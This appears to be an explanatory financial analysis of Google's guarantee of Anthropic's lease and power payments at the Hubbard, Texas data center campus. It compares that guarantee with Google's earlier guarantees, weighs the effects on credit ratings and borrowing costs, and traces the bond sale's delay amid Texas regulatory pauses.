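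Google's guarantee is unusual because it covers power payments as well as rent. At the TeraWulf and Cipher sites, Google backed only leases. At Hubbard, the banks are also financing a power plant, and Nexus has to recover its cost through Anthropic's electricity payments. If Google had backed only the rent, repayment of the power plant debt would have depended entirely on Anthropic.

How much this protects the banks depends on how Nexus charges for electricity. If Anthropic pays only for what it uses, it will owe almost nothing once it switches off its computers, and Google will have almost nothing to cover. Lenders to power plants therefore tend to want a fixed charge for keeping the plant available. Press accounts don't mention whether Anthropic pays one.

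### Does Google guarantee the rent or the debt?

In Bloomberg's account, relayed by TNW, Google guarantees the senior debt instead. The difference matters because a guarantor of rent pays when the tenant defaults, while a guarantor of debt pays when the borrower does. In the $100 million example, the two promises would cost the guarantor very different amounts:

| Event | Guarantor of rent and power payments owes | Guarantor of senior debt owes |
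|---|---|---|
| The tenant pays nothing for a year | $12m | $4.8m in interest |
| The tenant pays on time, but the $80m loan falls due and no one will refinance it | Nothing | $80m |
| Construction stops after the borrower has drawn $40m | Nothing | $40m plus interest |

Payments under a rent guarantee and a senior debt guarantee also go to different parties. A guarantor of rent owes the landlord, although lenders usually control the account that receives the payment. Whatever remains after the senior lenders are paid can go to the HoldCo lender and the owners. A guarantor of the senior debt owes the senior lenders directly, and no one else receives any of the payment.

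The Journal's version is very probably right. CNBC also reported that Google was backing Anthropic's obligations, according to Tolomia, and Colliander, who draws on the Financial Times, describes a guarantee of Anthropic's rent and power commitments. Bloomberg seems to use the same shorthand elsewhere. TNW, following Bloomberg, says Google has backstopped "debt payments" at several data centers, but in the TeraWulf and Cipher filings Google backs a tenant's lease obligations. Google may still have made a separate promise to the banks, since The Information describes its earlier support for Anthropic's computing as guarantees of both "leases and debt".

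Bankers might reasonably call a lease guarantee "support for the debt", because that is its purpose. At the earlier sites, the guarantee was also about as large as the debt.

### How much did Google guarantee at earlier sites?

Google's earlier guarantees cover Fluidstack's leases at sites meant for Anthropic. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes the agreement for the first two buildings at Lake Mariner, in New York State. TeraWulf later added a third building, according to TipRanks' *TeraWulf announces Fluidstack expansion with 160 MW CB-5 lease*. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack* gives the combined revenue. Cipher Mining announced a similar deal for its Barber Lake site in Texas. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack* describes the Abernathy deal, also in Texas.

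| Site | Computing capacity | Contracted revenue | Google's guarantee | What Google received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, first two buildings | Just over 200 MW | $3.7bn over 10 years | $1.8bn | Warrants for 41.0m TeraWulf shares, about 8% of the company |
| Lake Mariner, third building | 160 MW | $3.0bn over 10 years, by subtraction | $1.4bn | Warrants for another 32.5m shares, for a total of about 14% |
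| Barber Lake | 168 MW | $3bn over 10 years | $1.4bn | Warrants for 24.2m Cipher shares, about 5.4% of the company |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $9.5bn over 25 years | $1.3bn | Not stated |

Google guaranteed about half of the contracted revenue under the ten-year leases, but only 14% at Abernathy, where the lease lasts 25 years. The guarantees vary much less per megawatt, from $7.7 million to $9 million. TeraWulf expected its first two buildings to cost between $8 million and $10 million per megawatt, so Google seems to have based the size of its guarantees on the cost of construction, or on the debt that paid for it.

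The debt at two of the sites supports this. Cipher sold $1.4 billion of bonds for Barber Lake, the same amount as Google's guarantee. When Cipher later enlarged the site and offered another $333 million of bonds, Google agreed the same day to raise its guarantee, according to Cipher Mining's *Form 8-K* (2025). At Abernathy, Epoch AI's figure of $7.7 million of debt per megawatt comes to about $1.3 billion for the whole site, which also equals the guarantee.

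If the Hubbard banks asked for the same coverage, Google's cap would be close to the $14 billion bridge loan. The range per megawatt implies a cap of roughly $8 billion to $15 billion for a first phase of 1,000 to 1,700 MW. Both estimates are consistent with the Journal's "billions", but the banks may have accepted less. Press reports do not give the actual cap.

### What would happen if Anthropic missed a payment?

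Press reports on Hubbard establish only that Google covers certain payments if Anthropic defaults. They don't give the number of days late Anthropic could pay before defaulting, when Google would have to step in, or whether Google could choose how to do so. The details below come from the Lake Mariner contract, so they are a guide to what Nexus and Google may have agreed.

Suppose the tenant in the $100 million example fails to pay one month's $1 million bill. The landlord notifies Google, which may pay the bill itself to prevent a formal default but has no duty to do so at this point. Google has 15 days to say that it will pay, and its payment is due within 30 days of receiving a correct invoice.

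If the bill stays unpaid and becomes a formal default, the landlord sends Google a default notice. Google then has 30 days to check that the default is real and choose what to do. The same 30 days apply if the tenant becomes insolvent. Google has up to three choices:

- **Pay the rent for now.** Google pays the overdue $1 million and any later bills the tenant misses. The landlord pursues the tenant, in court if necessary, and passes on to Google whatever it recovers. Google can do this only while the tenant is solvent.
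- **Take over the lease.** Google pays the overdue rent and becomes the tenant.
- **Let the landlord end the lease.** Google pays a termination fee, up to a maximum set by a schedule, and owes nothing more. The landlord also gives up its claims against the old tenant.

The contract restricts Google's choice, described in TeraWulf's summary, between taking over the lease and paying the fee. During the first six years, Google can choose the fee only if the installed equipment can use less than half of a set amount of power. If the equipment can use half or more and the tenant is insolvent, Google has to take over the lease.

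Once Google becomes the tenant, it gains a right to end the lease early. This right presumably keeps its commitment near the $1.8 billion it promised. Without the right, taking over the ten-year lease could cost Google far more, since the contracted revenue is $3.7 billion. TeraWulf did not publish the terms of the right or the schedule of termination fees.

Google's money should reach the lenders before the landlord can spend it. Data center bonds often require the tenant to pay rent into a "lockbox", an account controlled by a trustee who sets aside money for the debt first, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*. At Lake Mariner, Google must pay any termination fee into an account named in an agreement with the lenders. Hubbard's banks almost certainly asked for something similar, though the project's account arrangements are unreported.

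In the example, $1 million from Google would cover the month's running costs and all the interest, with some left for the owners. Lenders often let borrowers pay essential costs such as fuel first, because a power plant that stops running earns nothing.

A termination fee takes longer and could arrive 90 days after the default notice. After Google's 30-day review, the landlord has up to 45 days to send the invoice, and Google then has 15 days to pay. Lenders often require a cash reserve to pay interest during such gaps.

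If Google pays the fee, the landlord can look for a new tenant for the empty building. Google also receives a share of the landlord company equal to the fee divided by the total cost of developing the site. For example, a $900 million fee for a site that cost $1 billion to develop would give Google 90% of the company.

Finding someone to use the building after a default may be harder at Hubbard than at Lake Mariner. Fluidstack is the tenant at Lake Mariner, and its customers use the computers. If Fluidstack failed, those customers might still want the space. The contract requires Google, if it takes over the lease, to offer the largest of them up to 12 months' continued access. At Hubbard, Anthropic is both the tenant and the main user. If Anthropic defaulted, the campus would probably also have lost its main source of demand.

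The Lake Mariner guarantee has two gaps that would matter to lenders at Hubbard if the same terms apply. First, Google covers only rent that the tenant owes, so if the power plant kept failing and the lease let Anthropic pay less rent as a result, Google would not cover the difference. Second, if the tenant breaches a term that doesn't involve money and the landlord decides to end the lease, Google may take over the lease but doesn't have to. If Google declines, its guarantee ends without a payment.

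### When does the guarantee start?

The Hubbard guarantee takes effect only when the data center is complete, according to the Financial Times report that Colliander relays. Until then, debt investors bear the completion risk. The earlier contracts work much the same way. At Lake Mariner, each guarantee starts when its lease begins, which is also when the tenant starts to owe rent.

Google's guarantee covers Anthropic's rent, so it gives the banks little protection before any rent is due. Google apparently did not promise to finish the campus or repay the loan, either of which would have protected the banks during construction. The banks could therefore lend billions of dollars before Google becomes liable for any of it. If Anthropic failed during construction, the banks would lose the tenant they were counting on, and Google would probably owe them nothing under this guarantee.

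It is unclear what "complete" means for a campus with four leases. If Hubbard follows Lake Mariner, the guarantee will start separately for each lease. Based on Nexus's state filings, it would then start in October 2027 for the first lease and January 2028 for the next, with at least one building not expected until 2029. If the guarantee requires the whole first phase to be complete, none of it may apply before 2029. The same uncertainty applies to the power payments, since the plant could be running before all the buildings are ready.

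Google's guarantee may not take effect until after the banks' loan is due. If the unconfirmed report of a one-year bridge loan is right and the banks signed in August 2026, the loan will fall due about two months before Building 1 is complete. The banks are relying on bond buyers to value a guarantee that will begin later.

At Lake Mariner, Google gave lenders some protection before its guarantee began by pledging its TeraWulf warrants to them. Cipher's bondholders have a similar claim on Google's Cipher warrants during construction. Such a pledge would normally let lenders take the warrants meant to pay Google for its guarantee if the borrower defaulted before the guarantee took effect. It is not known whether Google has pledged its expected share of Hubbard in this way.

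The reports also don't give an end date for the guarantee. At Lake Mariner, the guarantee lasts until the lease expires, unless Google takes over the lease or pays the fee first. The Hubbard banks would want coverage for at least as long as the new bonds are outstanding, but they might not need it for the full length of Anthropic's leases. At Abernathy, Google guaranteed only a small part of the 25-year commitment.

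### What is a 20% stake worth?

According to Dunya News, Google expects to receive its stake in return for its support. This suggests that Google is providing the guarantee instead of cash for the shares, and the reports do not mention a cash purchase.

In the earlier deals, Google received warrants to buy shares in TeraWulf and Cipher for one cent each, or about $410,000 for its first 41 million TeraWulf shares. Both companies have other business, and both are listed on the stock market, so Google can sell the shares once it exercises the warrants. Nexus is private and has no listed stock to offer. At Hubbard, Google would instead own part of a single project, with no public market for its shares.

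The value of Google's stake depends heavily on what the finished campus is worth. If Nexus draws the full $16.3 billion of debt and the campus is worth $20 billion, the owners' equity is worth $3.7 billion and Google's share about $740 million. Google's share falls to $340 million if the campus is worth $18 billion, and to nothing if it is worth $16 billion.

The Cipher deal gives a rough idea of what Google has charged for a guarantee. Cipher promised that Google's shares in Cipher would be worth at least $430 million when Google could first exercise its warrants, and that it would make up any shortfall in shares or cash. The $430 million minimum was about 31 cents for each dollar of the original $1.4 billion guarantee. Cipher raised the minimum to $435 million when it enlarged the site.

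At the price Google got from Cipher, a $14 billion guarantee at Hubbard would earn it $4.3 billion. For a 20% stake to be worth that much, the owners' equity would have to be worth about $21.5 billion, and the campus nearly $38 billion including debt. Those values are hard to believe for a package of about $16 billion, so Google probably guaranteed much less than the bridge loan or accepted a lower price than it got from Cipher. A smaller guarantee would fit the Journal's account of a bare minimum, but not the pattern at Barber Lake and Abernathy, where the guarantee matched the debt.

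Google may also be receiving a cash fee from Nexus or Anthropic, though press accounts don't mention one. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on October 26 before its planned stock listing, is a likely place to find any fee and the guarantee's cap and duration, because companies must describe their important commitments in these filings.

### Why else would Google support the project?

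Google wants customers to use its TPU chips, and Anthropic plans to install them at Hubbard. The Information reported that Google explored placing TPUs with cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Crusoe in 2025, but most of those talks failed. Google then arranged for Fluidstack to help supply TPUs to Anthropic and backed the effort with guarantees. At Hubbard, Google is extending this approach to a campus that Anthropic leases directly. How much Google earns from each chip has not been reported.

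Google also owns part of Anthropic. It invested $300 million for roughly 10% in 2023 and another $2 billion soon afterward, and in April 2026 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion more, according to Tolomia. Anthropic needs computing power to serve more customers, so a campus that opens on time could raise the value of Google's investment. This may partly explain why Google would accept a lower price for its guarantee at Hubbard, but not fully, because Google had much the same interest in Anthropic when it negotiated with Cipher.

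Google could also end up with the computing capacity for itself. The Lake Mariner contract describes the option to take over Fluidstack's lease as something Google wanted, as well as a protection for the landlord. A similar right at Hubbard would give Google a finished campus with its own power supply, already fitted out for TPUs. Google would still have to reach terms with whoever owned the chips, or install its own. At Lake Mariner, other companies with equipment in the buildings also got the right to make up missed payments and, in some cases, to take over the lease. If Broadcom or the lenders behind Anthropic's chips have similar rights at Hubbard, Google may not be the only company able to take over the lease there.

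## How does a guarantee from Google make borrowing easier?

Google's guarantee gives lenders a much stronger company to collect from if Anthropic stops paying, so they can charge less interest and lend more against the same rent. According to 金融界, a source told Bloomberg that the Hubbard financing became easier to arrange after Anthropic secured the lease and Google agreed to guarantee it. The source mentioned the two events together, so it is hard to tell how much Google's guarantee helped.

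### Google's credit in place of Anthropic's

Alphabet, Google's parent, has one of the highest credit ratings of any company. S&P rates it AA+ with a stable outlook, one notch below the top, according to fi-desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. Moody's rated it Aa2 in February 2026, one notch lower than S&P's rating.

Anthropic's first known credit rating is BB+, one notch below investment grade and nine below Alphabet's S&P rating. KBRA, a smaller agency than S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issued it in June 2026. The rating stayed private until October, when the Financial Times obtained documents about it, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). KBRA had Anthropic's revenue, adjusted operating income and a second-quarter forecast, but not its free cash flow. It estimated the missing figures and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model,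 according to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*.

Later judgments were similar. In October, KBRA rated new debt that depends on Anthropic's lease payments for chips BB+ with a positive outlook, and Morningstar DBRS rated it BB. The investment firm Blackstone had told partners to expect an investment-grade rating for Anthropic by the end of the year. After guidance from the main agencies, it told them to expect a rating in the upper part of junk, according to 中财网's *黑石：Anthropic在IPO后或只能获得“垃圾”评级* (2026). At that point S&P, Moody's and Fitch had not formally rated Anthropic. Fund managers still expected a BB rating in late November, after Anthropic's stock listing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026).

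Anthropic's junk rating probably reflects the size of its future bills. The company has more than $112 billion in cash and, at the end of June, had no debt on its own balance sheet. However, its prospectus lists $900.9 billion of commitments through 2045, of which only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic can pay that amount from cash, but its ability to pay the rest depends on its growth. If the Hubbard leases run for ten years, as at Lake Mariner, the lenders will be relying on Anthropic's rent until at least 2037, and Google's guarantee will be worth most to them in the later years.

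A guarantee can reduce a lender's expected loss, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tenant has a 3% chance of defaulting in a given year, and lenders would lose 40% of their money if it did. Their expected loss is 1.2% of the loan a year, so they need at least 1.2 percentage points of extra interest to break even. If a guarantor with a 0.05% chance of failing that year covers every payment, lenders lose money only if both companies fail. Even if the tenant always defaulted when the guarantor failed, the expected loss would be only 0.02%. If the guarantor covered only half of the loss, the expected loss would be about 0.6%, half of what it is without a guarantee.

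Press reports name Google as the guarantor, but the credit ratings belong to its parent company, Alphabet. A parent is not automatically liable for a subsidiary's guarantee, so the banks will have checked which company signed. The difference is probably small, because Google earns most of Alphabet's income.

### How much interest can a guarantee save?

Bankers call this kind of support credit enhancement. Semafor's *Liz’s view* compares it to parents cosigning the lease on a first apartment.

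The best evidence of what a guarantee is worth to Anthropic comes from the chip financing that Broadcom supported. Investors accepted 5.75% on the part with Broadcom's support. On the smaller part, which rests on Anthropic's credit alone, investors got about 8.5%, according to 许, or about 2.75 percentage points more. While the deal was still under negotiation, Semafor reported rates of 4.75% to 5% and 8.75% to 9%, a gap of about four points.

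On a $14 billion loan, each percentage point of interest costs $140 million a year, so a saving of 2.75 points would be worth $385 million a year. Two years of those savings would roughly cover the $740 million value of Google's stake in the earlier example of a $20 billion campus.

The 2.75-point gap probably overstates what a guarantee alone is worth, because the investors without Broadcom's support also rank behind those with it for repayment. Broadcom's promise to cover most of the chip debt is also broader than Google's promise at Hubbard.

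Yields also change for reasons unrelated to guarantees. In October 2026 banks completed another chip financing for Anthropic, a $63 billion deal called Project North Star. Blackstone's funds bought $9 billion of the deal's junior debt at a yield above 10%, according to 中财网. Similar debt had yielded about 8.5% four months earlier, when KBRA's grade was the same and its outlook slightly less favorable. North Star included about four times as much junior debt, and lenders had become more cautious by October.

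A guarantee can also bring in new lenders. If it lifts a bond's rating from BB+ (junk) to BBB- (investment grade), insurers and pension funds that can hold little junk debt can buy the bond, and the extra competition lowers the interest rate further. A borrower with no finished projects may be unable to borrow at all without a guarantee. Semafor suggests TeraWulf and Cipher may have been in this position before Google backed them.

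### Why the same rent supports a larger loan

Lenders want a project's income to exceed its debt payments by a safety margin. They set the margin as a cover ratio, which is annual income after running costs divided by annual debt payments. If the borrower pays only interest, the largest loan a project can carry is:

Debt capacity = annual rent after costs ÷ required cover ratio ÷ interest rate

In this invented example, a campus earns $1.5 billion a year in rent after costs:

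| Terms | Cover ratio | Interest rate | Debt capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 1.5 | 10% | $10.0bn |
| Guarantee changes only the cover ratio | 1.3 | 10% | $11.5bn |
| Guarantee changes only the interest rate | 1.5 | 7% | $14.3bn |
| Guarantee changes both | 1.3 | 7% | $16.5bn |

The same rent supports 65% more debt with the guarantee, mostly because the interest rate is lower. The effect is smaller if the rent has to cover principal as well as interest. With equal annual payments over 15 years, the amount the borrower can raise increases from $7.6 billion to $10.5 billion, or 38%.

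The formula also gives the rent a project needs to support a loan of a given size. To support $15 billion of interest-only debt, the campus would need $2.25 billion a year after costs on the harder terms and about $1.37 billion on the easier ones. Anthropic's rent at Hubbard is unpublished, but tenants at Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy agreed to pay roughly $1.8 million to $2.3 million a year per megawatt. At those rents, 1,000 MW would bring in $1.8 billion to $2.3 billion a year before costs, excluding power payments. That could support $15 billion on the easier terms but probably not on the harder ones. A first phase of 1,700 MW could probably support it on either, so the guarantee may have mattered more to the loan's size if the campus is at the smaller end of the range.

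A lower cover ratio also leaves lenders with a smaller margin if income falls. At a ratio of 1.5, income can fall by a third before it no longer covers the interest, compared with 23% at 1.3. Lenders can accept this when the main danger is that the tenant stops paying, because the guarantor would then make up the difference. But the smaller margin also has to absorb losses that the guarantor doesn't cover, such as losses from a long breakdown at the power plant.

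### What have lenders accepted at other data centers?

Google's support has not been enough to make bonds for unfinished data centers investment grade. In December 2025, the developers of Abernathy offered $1.28 billion of five-year junk bonds to pay for part of its construction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025). In April 2026, the Meridian joint venture sold $5.7 billion of junk bonds to build two data centers in Indiana, where Google backs Fluidstack's lease. Investors still ordered more than three times the amount on offer, according to White & Case.

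Bonds for sites with highly rated tenants have also been junk. Fleet Data Centers sold $3.8 billion of high-yield notes for a Nevada site already leased in full to an investment-grade company, according to Fleet's lawyers at Milbank (2026). Cipher, now Cipher Digital, marketed $810 million of junk bonds at about 6.25% for Stingray, a 100 MW site in West Texas that Amazon will lease for 15 years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*).

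Some developers got higher ratings. Hut 8 (2026), another former bitcoin miner, sold $4.25 billion of investment-grade notes for its Beacon Point project. KBRA (2026) gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a Michigan campus that Related Digital and Blackstone had yet to build. Ratings can be higher still for finished buildings. KBRA (2026) gave an A+ rating to loans that QTS, a data center company, had secured with 12 fully leased sites.

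Volta, a cloud company, had only just launched when it signed a six-year, $10 billion computing contract with Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). It leases its first building, in Norway, from a bitcoin miner (Stanciuc, 2026, *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*). In October 2026, banks marketed Volta's $5 billion debt with high interest rates and a provision tied to credit ratings (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026, *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*).

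In the table, a dash marks a detail that is unconfirmed.

| Project | Tenant or customer | Guarantor | Rating | Yield | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack | Google | High yield | — | December 2025 | Under construction |
| Fleet, Nevada | Unnamed investment-grade company | None named | High yield | — | February 2026 | Construction funding |
| Meridian, Indiana | Fluidstack | Google | High yield | — | April 2026 | Construction funding |
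| Related Digital, Michigan | Oracle subsidiary | Oracle | BBB | — | May 2026 | Construction funding |
| Stingray, Texas | Amazon | None named | High yield | About 6.25% | June 2026 | Under construction |
| Beacon Point | — | — | Investment grade | — | June 2026 | — |
| QTS, 12 sites | Investment-grade companies | None named | A+ | — | July 2026 | Finished |
| Volta, Norway | Anthropic, as a computing customer | — | — | High, no figure | October 2026 | — |

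The table shows more about ratings than about prices, but the debt at Lake Mariner adds a little evidence on prices. Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent there, and the debt carries 7.75% interest, about 1.5 points more than the yield on Stingray. This may mean that lenders prefer a lease signed by a strong company to a weaker company's lease with a partial guarantee. It may also reflect the different dates, sites and developers.

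Comparing these deals does not isolate the effect of a guarantee, because the tenants, agencies, lease lengths and market conditions also differ. Volta's lenders depend on a new company's ability to run a cloud business, which the Hubbard banks do not. And if Google mainly backs developers who would struggle to borrow alone, projects with its guarantee could pay more to borrow than projects without one, even when the guarantee saves them a lot.

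### Why would the Hubbard bonds still be high yield?

According to Colliander, the Financial Times reported in early August that the planned bonds were likely to be rated junk even with Google's guarantee. No published rating has confirmed this, and no report has given the expected grade within the junk range.

Completion risk is probably the main reason, because Google's guarantee begins only when the data center is complete. Fleet and Stingray had strong tenants, but their bonds were rated junk while the sites were unfinished.

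Construction risk does not always lead to a junk rating. The Michigan campus is comparable to Hubbard because it also has four buildings, and its $14 billion of notes match the Hubbard bridge loan in size. Oracle guarantees all four leases. S&P rates Oracle BBB with a negative outlook, and KBRA also rated the notes BBB, although another agency might have rated them differently. An unfinished project can therefore get about the same grade as its guarantor. Google is a much stronger guarantor than Oracle, so Hubbard's weaknesses must come from something other than its guarantor's credit.

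One of them is the developer. Hubbard is Nexus's first project, while Blackstone is a sponsor in Michigan. If costs rise at Hubbard, Nexus has few other assets to sell or borrow against, and it has already raised a $1.3 billion loan that ranks behind the banks' loans. A large sponsor can add money to a troubled project to protect its investment, though it may not be obliged to.

The power plant is another risk. Nexus has to finish both the plant and the buildings before Anthropic can use the campus. If, hypothetically, each had an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that both would be ready is 81%. The plant also has to run reliably for years afterward, with no grid connection as a backup. Fleet's site, by contrast, includes an electrical substation, which suggests it will take power from the grid. Investors had already asked for a higher return at Project Walleye, the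 Meta-led project with its own power supply.

Google also limited the guarantee, reportedly to the minimum the banks needed. In the earlier example, a $16.5 billion loan at 7% costs about $1.15 billion a year in interest. A guarantee capped at $8 billion, the low end of the range suggested by Google's earlier deals, could cover that interest for almost seven years, but that would leave nothing to repay the loan itself. For that, bondholders would still depend on Anthropic, a new tenant or the sale of the campus.

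For these reasons, data center bonds often include extra protections. For example, many borrowers must offer to buy back bonds with half of their surplus cash before they pay dividends, according to White & Case. Such terms help after the campus opens but do little to help Nexus finish it.

A junk rating would also matter because the bond sale would be so large. Replacing the $14 billion bridge loan would take about two and a half times as much as the $5.7 billion Meridian bond, which was the largest AI-related junk bond sale in dollars at the time. US developers of AI infrastructure sold $26.6 billion of junk bonds in the first four months of 2026.

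### Are the banks really lending to Google?

The analysis service Global Data Center Hub argues that the banks are in effect pricing the Hubbard debt on Google's financial strength, as Colliander reports. On this view, Anthropic's credit matters only because a default by Anthropic would trigger the guarantee, and bond buyers would take over the same arrangement when they refinance the bridge loan.

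If lenders relied only on Google's credit, Hubbard's debt should cost only a little more than Google's own. In August 2026 Alphabet sold five-year bonds with a 4.875% coupon, according to fi-desk's *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026). The rate on the Hubbard bridge loan is undisclosed, but Lake Mariner's 7.75% is nearly three percentage points above Alphabet's rate. The two debts date from different times, and the Lake Mariner rate might have been much higher without Google's backing. Still, a gap that large suggests that lenders there were also charging for risks other than Google's credit.

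Broadcom's chip guarantee came closer to making lenders indifferent to who the tenant was. According to Semafor's source, the interest rate under discussion for the guaranteed part was close to what Broadcom itself pays to borrow.

The claim also assumes that Google's credit will stay strong. According to fi-desk, S&P adds debt-like obligations when it assesses large technology companies, and it judges guarantees case by case. KBRA's *AI Credit* (2026) counts guarantees among the fast-growing commitments that companies such as Alphabet keep off their balance sheets. Google's guarantees therefore reduce its own capacity to borrow. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free operating cash flow across the six largest hyperscalers, including Alphabet, in 2026 and 2027, meaning they will spend more on operations and investment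 than they take in.

If Alphabet lost its high rating, its guarantees would be worth less. Semafor gives the example of Ambac and MBIA, which insured more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. When agencies downgraded the two insurers, the bonds those companies had insured also lost their high ratings. A similar collapse is unlikely at Alphabet because it has large profits from advertising and more room to borrow than most of its rivals, whereas the insurers' main business was guaranteeing bonds.

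The claim will fit Hubbard better once the campus is open, because Google's guarantee will be in force and most of the completion risk will be gone. For payments within the guarantee's limits, lenders will mainly need to worry about Google's ability to pay. Bonds sold at that stage could earn a better rating than bonds sold during construction, so Nexus might be able to refinance again at a lower rate.

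## Why was the planned bond sale put off?

The bond sale was probably put off because investors had grown wary of data center debt in general, while Texas politics added to their doubts about Hubbard. Bloomberg reported on October 28, 2026, that the sale was on hold. The plan had been to sell $5 billion to $7 billion of high-yield bonds in September, but the sales might now be spread over the next year. Governor Greg Abbott had paused new grid connections for Texas data centers in August, but that pause probably doesn't apply to Hubbard because it is getting its own power plant. Abbott's September pause on environmental permits was a more serious threat.

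### Why did the banks want to sell?

A bridge loan suits a bank best when the borrower repays it quickly, because regulators make the bank hold some of its shareholders' money against the loan until then. If the requirement is 10%, for example, a $2 billion loan ties up $200 million that the bank could otherwise use to support new lending.

The Hubbard loan also added to large banks' already heavy exposure to AI data centers. They had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centers leased to Oracle, according to 董, citing an August 5 Financial Times report. A fall in demand for AI computing could damage those loans and Hubbard's at the same time. Some lenders had turned to risk-transfer deals, in which a bank keeps a loan but pays outside investors to absorb part of any loss.

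Selling bonds spreads the debt among many investors and, at least in August, was faster and cheaper than bank lending for very large AI projects. The banks expected to sell several separate bonds and perhaps to refinance part of the debt in the leveraged loan market, where funds buy loans made to borrowers with low credit ratings.

The September sale would have repaid only $5 billion to $7 billion of the $14 billion bridge loan, leaving $7 billion to $9 billion to refinance. At $7 billion, it would still have been larger than Meridian's $5.7 billion sale in April.

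### What did Texas pause?

On August 3 Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the state's main power grid. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), he directed the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, to finish the audit before any of these projects could advance. They also had to refuse a connection to any project that didn't comply.

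The audit collects information from developers on tax breaks and other public money, electricity use and on-site generation, water and cooling, effects on neighbors, and ownership. Abbott said he was concerned about the strain on the grid. ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and data centers accounted for roughly 90% of them.

ERCOT responded by postponing Batch Zero, its first attempt to study large power users as a group instead of one at a time. It had planned to announce on August 7 how it would classify each applicant (DLA Piper, *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit*, 2026) and to allocate power by spring 2027 (Webb, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*, 2026). The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up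 to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026).

Many projects fell outside the order, which doesn't cover data centers that already have a connection or aren't asking for one. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) put the number of large data centers facing possible delays at about 300.

Abbott closed part of that gap on September 21 by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT and the state's water planning board had finished their audits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The commission's permits cover air pollution from gas-fired power plants and stormwater runoff from construction sites (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). A developer that avoids the grid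 by burning gas on site still needs them.

Some permitting continued at first despite the pause. Two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's letter, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). The commission then said it had suspended the stormwater permits in question, and it shut down its automated filing system so that staff would review each application.

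Permit reviews have since resumed. Abbott's office told the commission on November 13 that grid officials had finished collecting information on community impacts, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), reprinted from The Texas Tribune. The commission has already granted an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026).

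The grid pause still appears to be in force. The Gilmer Mirror reports that ERCOT had finished gathering information on only one of the issues Abbott raised, though Focal News less precisely describes ERCOT's audit as finished. By November 5, ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects. It plans to give its full findings to the Public Utility Commission on December 10, and the commissioners will discuss them on December 17.

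### Could either pause stop work at Hubbard?

The grid pause could stop Hubbard only if the campus needed a grid connection, and Nexus plans to run the first phase on its own gas plant. The audit applies to projects in ERCOT's connection process, and the penalty is losing the connection, although a subheading in Abbott's press release refers to "any data center project". Nexus might want a grid connection later, as a backup or to expand toward 7.7 GW, and would then have to join the queue, but that should not affect the buildings that the $16 billion pays for.

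The permit pause is harder to rule out as a reason for the delay. Nexus told Hill County in February that it had its permits for the plant, but it has probably enlarged the plant since then. If the larger plant needed a new or amended air permit that Nexus didn't have by September 21, Nexus could not have received one before mid-November.

A pause of less than eight weeks is short for a project with buildings due as late as 2029, and Nexus could have kept working under any permits it already held. But in September nobody knew how long the pause would last, so an investor deciding that month whether to buy the bonds would have wanted proof that every permit was in place. The pause should have been manageable if Nexus had that proof, but without it the banks would have had difficulty selling the bonds at all.

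### Why might bond buyers worry anyway?

Texas might impose stricter rules on data centers while the bonds were outstanding. According to Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*, Abbott lost his reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had pledged an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes new protections. She takes office in January. In July she had called for a ban on new approvals, which might spare a campus that already had all its approvals, but a broader moratorium might still affect it. The bond sale was already on hold before the election, but investors could see the risk earlier because a poll in late July had put Abbott only one point ahead.

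The legislature also meets in January 2027, and the Public Utility Commission is likely to ask it for more power over data centers, according to the law firm Troutman. The firm advises lenders on projects tied to grid connections to check what their contracts say about changes in the law, events outside the parties' control, and termination. Hubbard's bondholders would have similar questions about the lease, whose terms are not public, such as whether Anthropic could leave if a new rule delayed the campus by a year.

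A delay would be expensive even if Anthropic stayed as the tenant. At Lake Mariner's rate of 7.75%, six more months of interest on a fully drawn bridge loan would cost roughly $540 million before the delayed buildings earned any rent, and Google's guarantee would not yet be in force.

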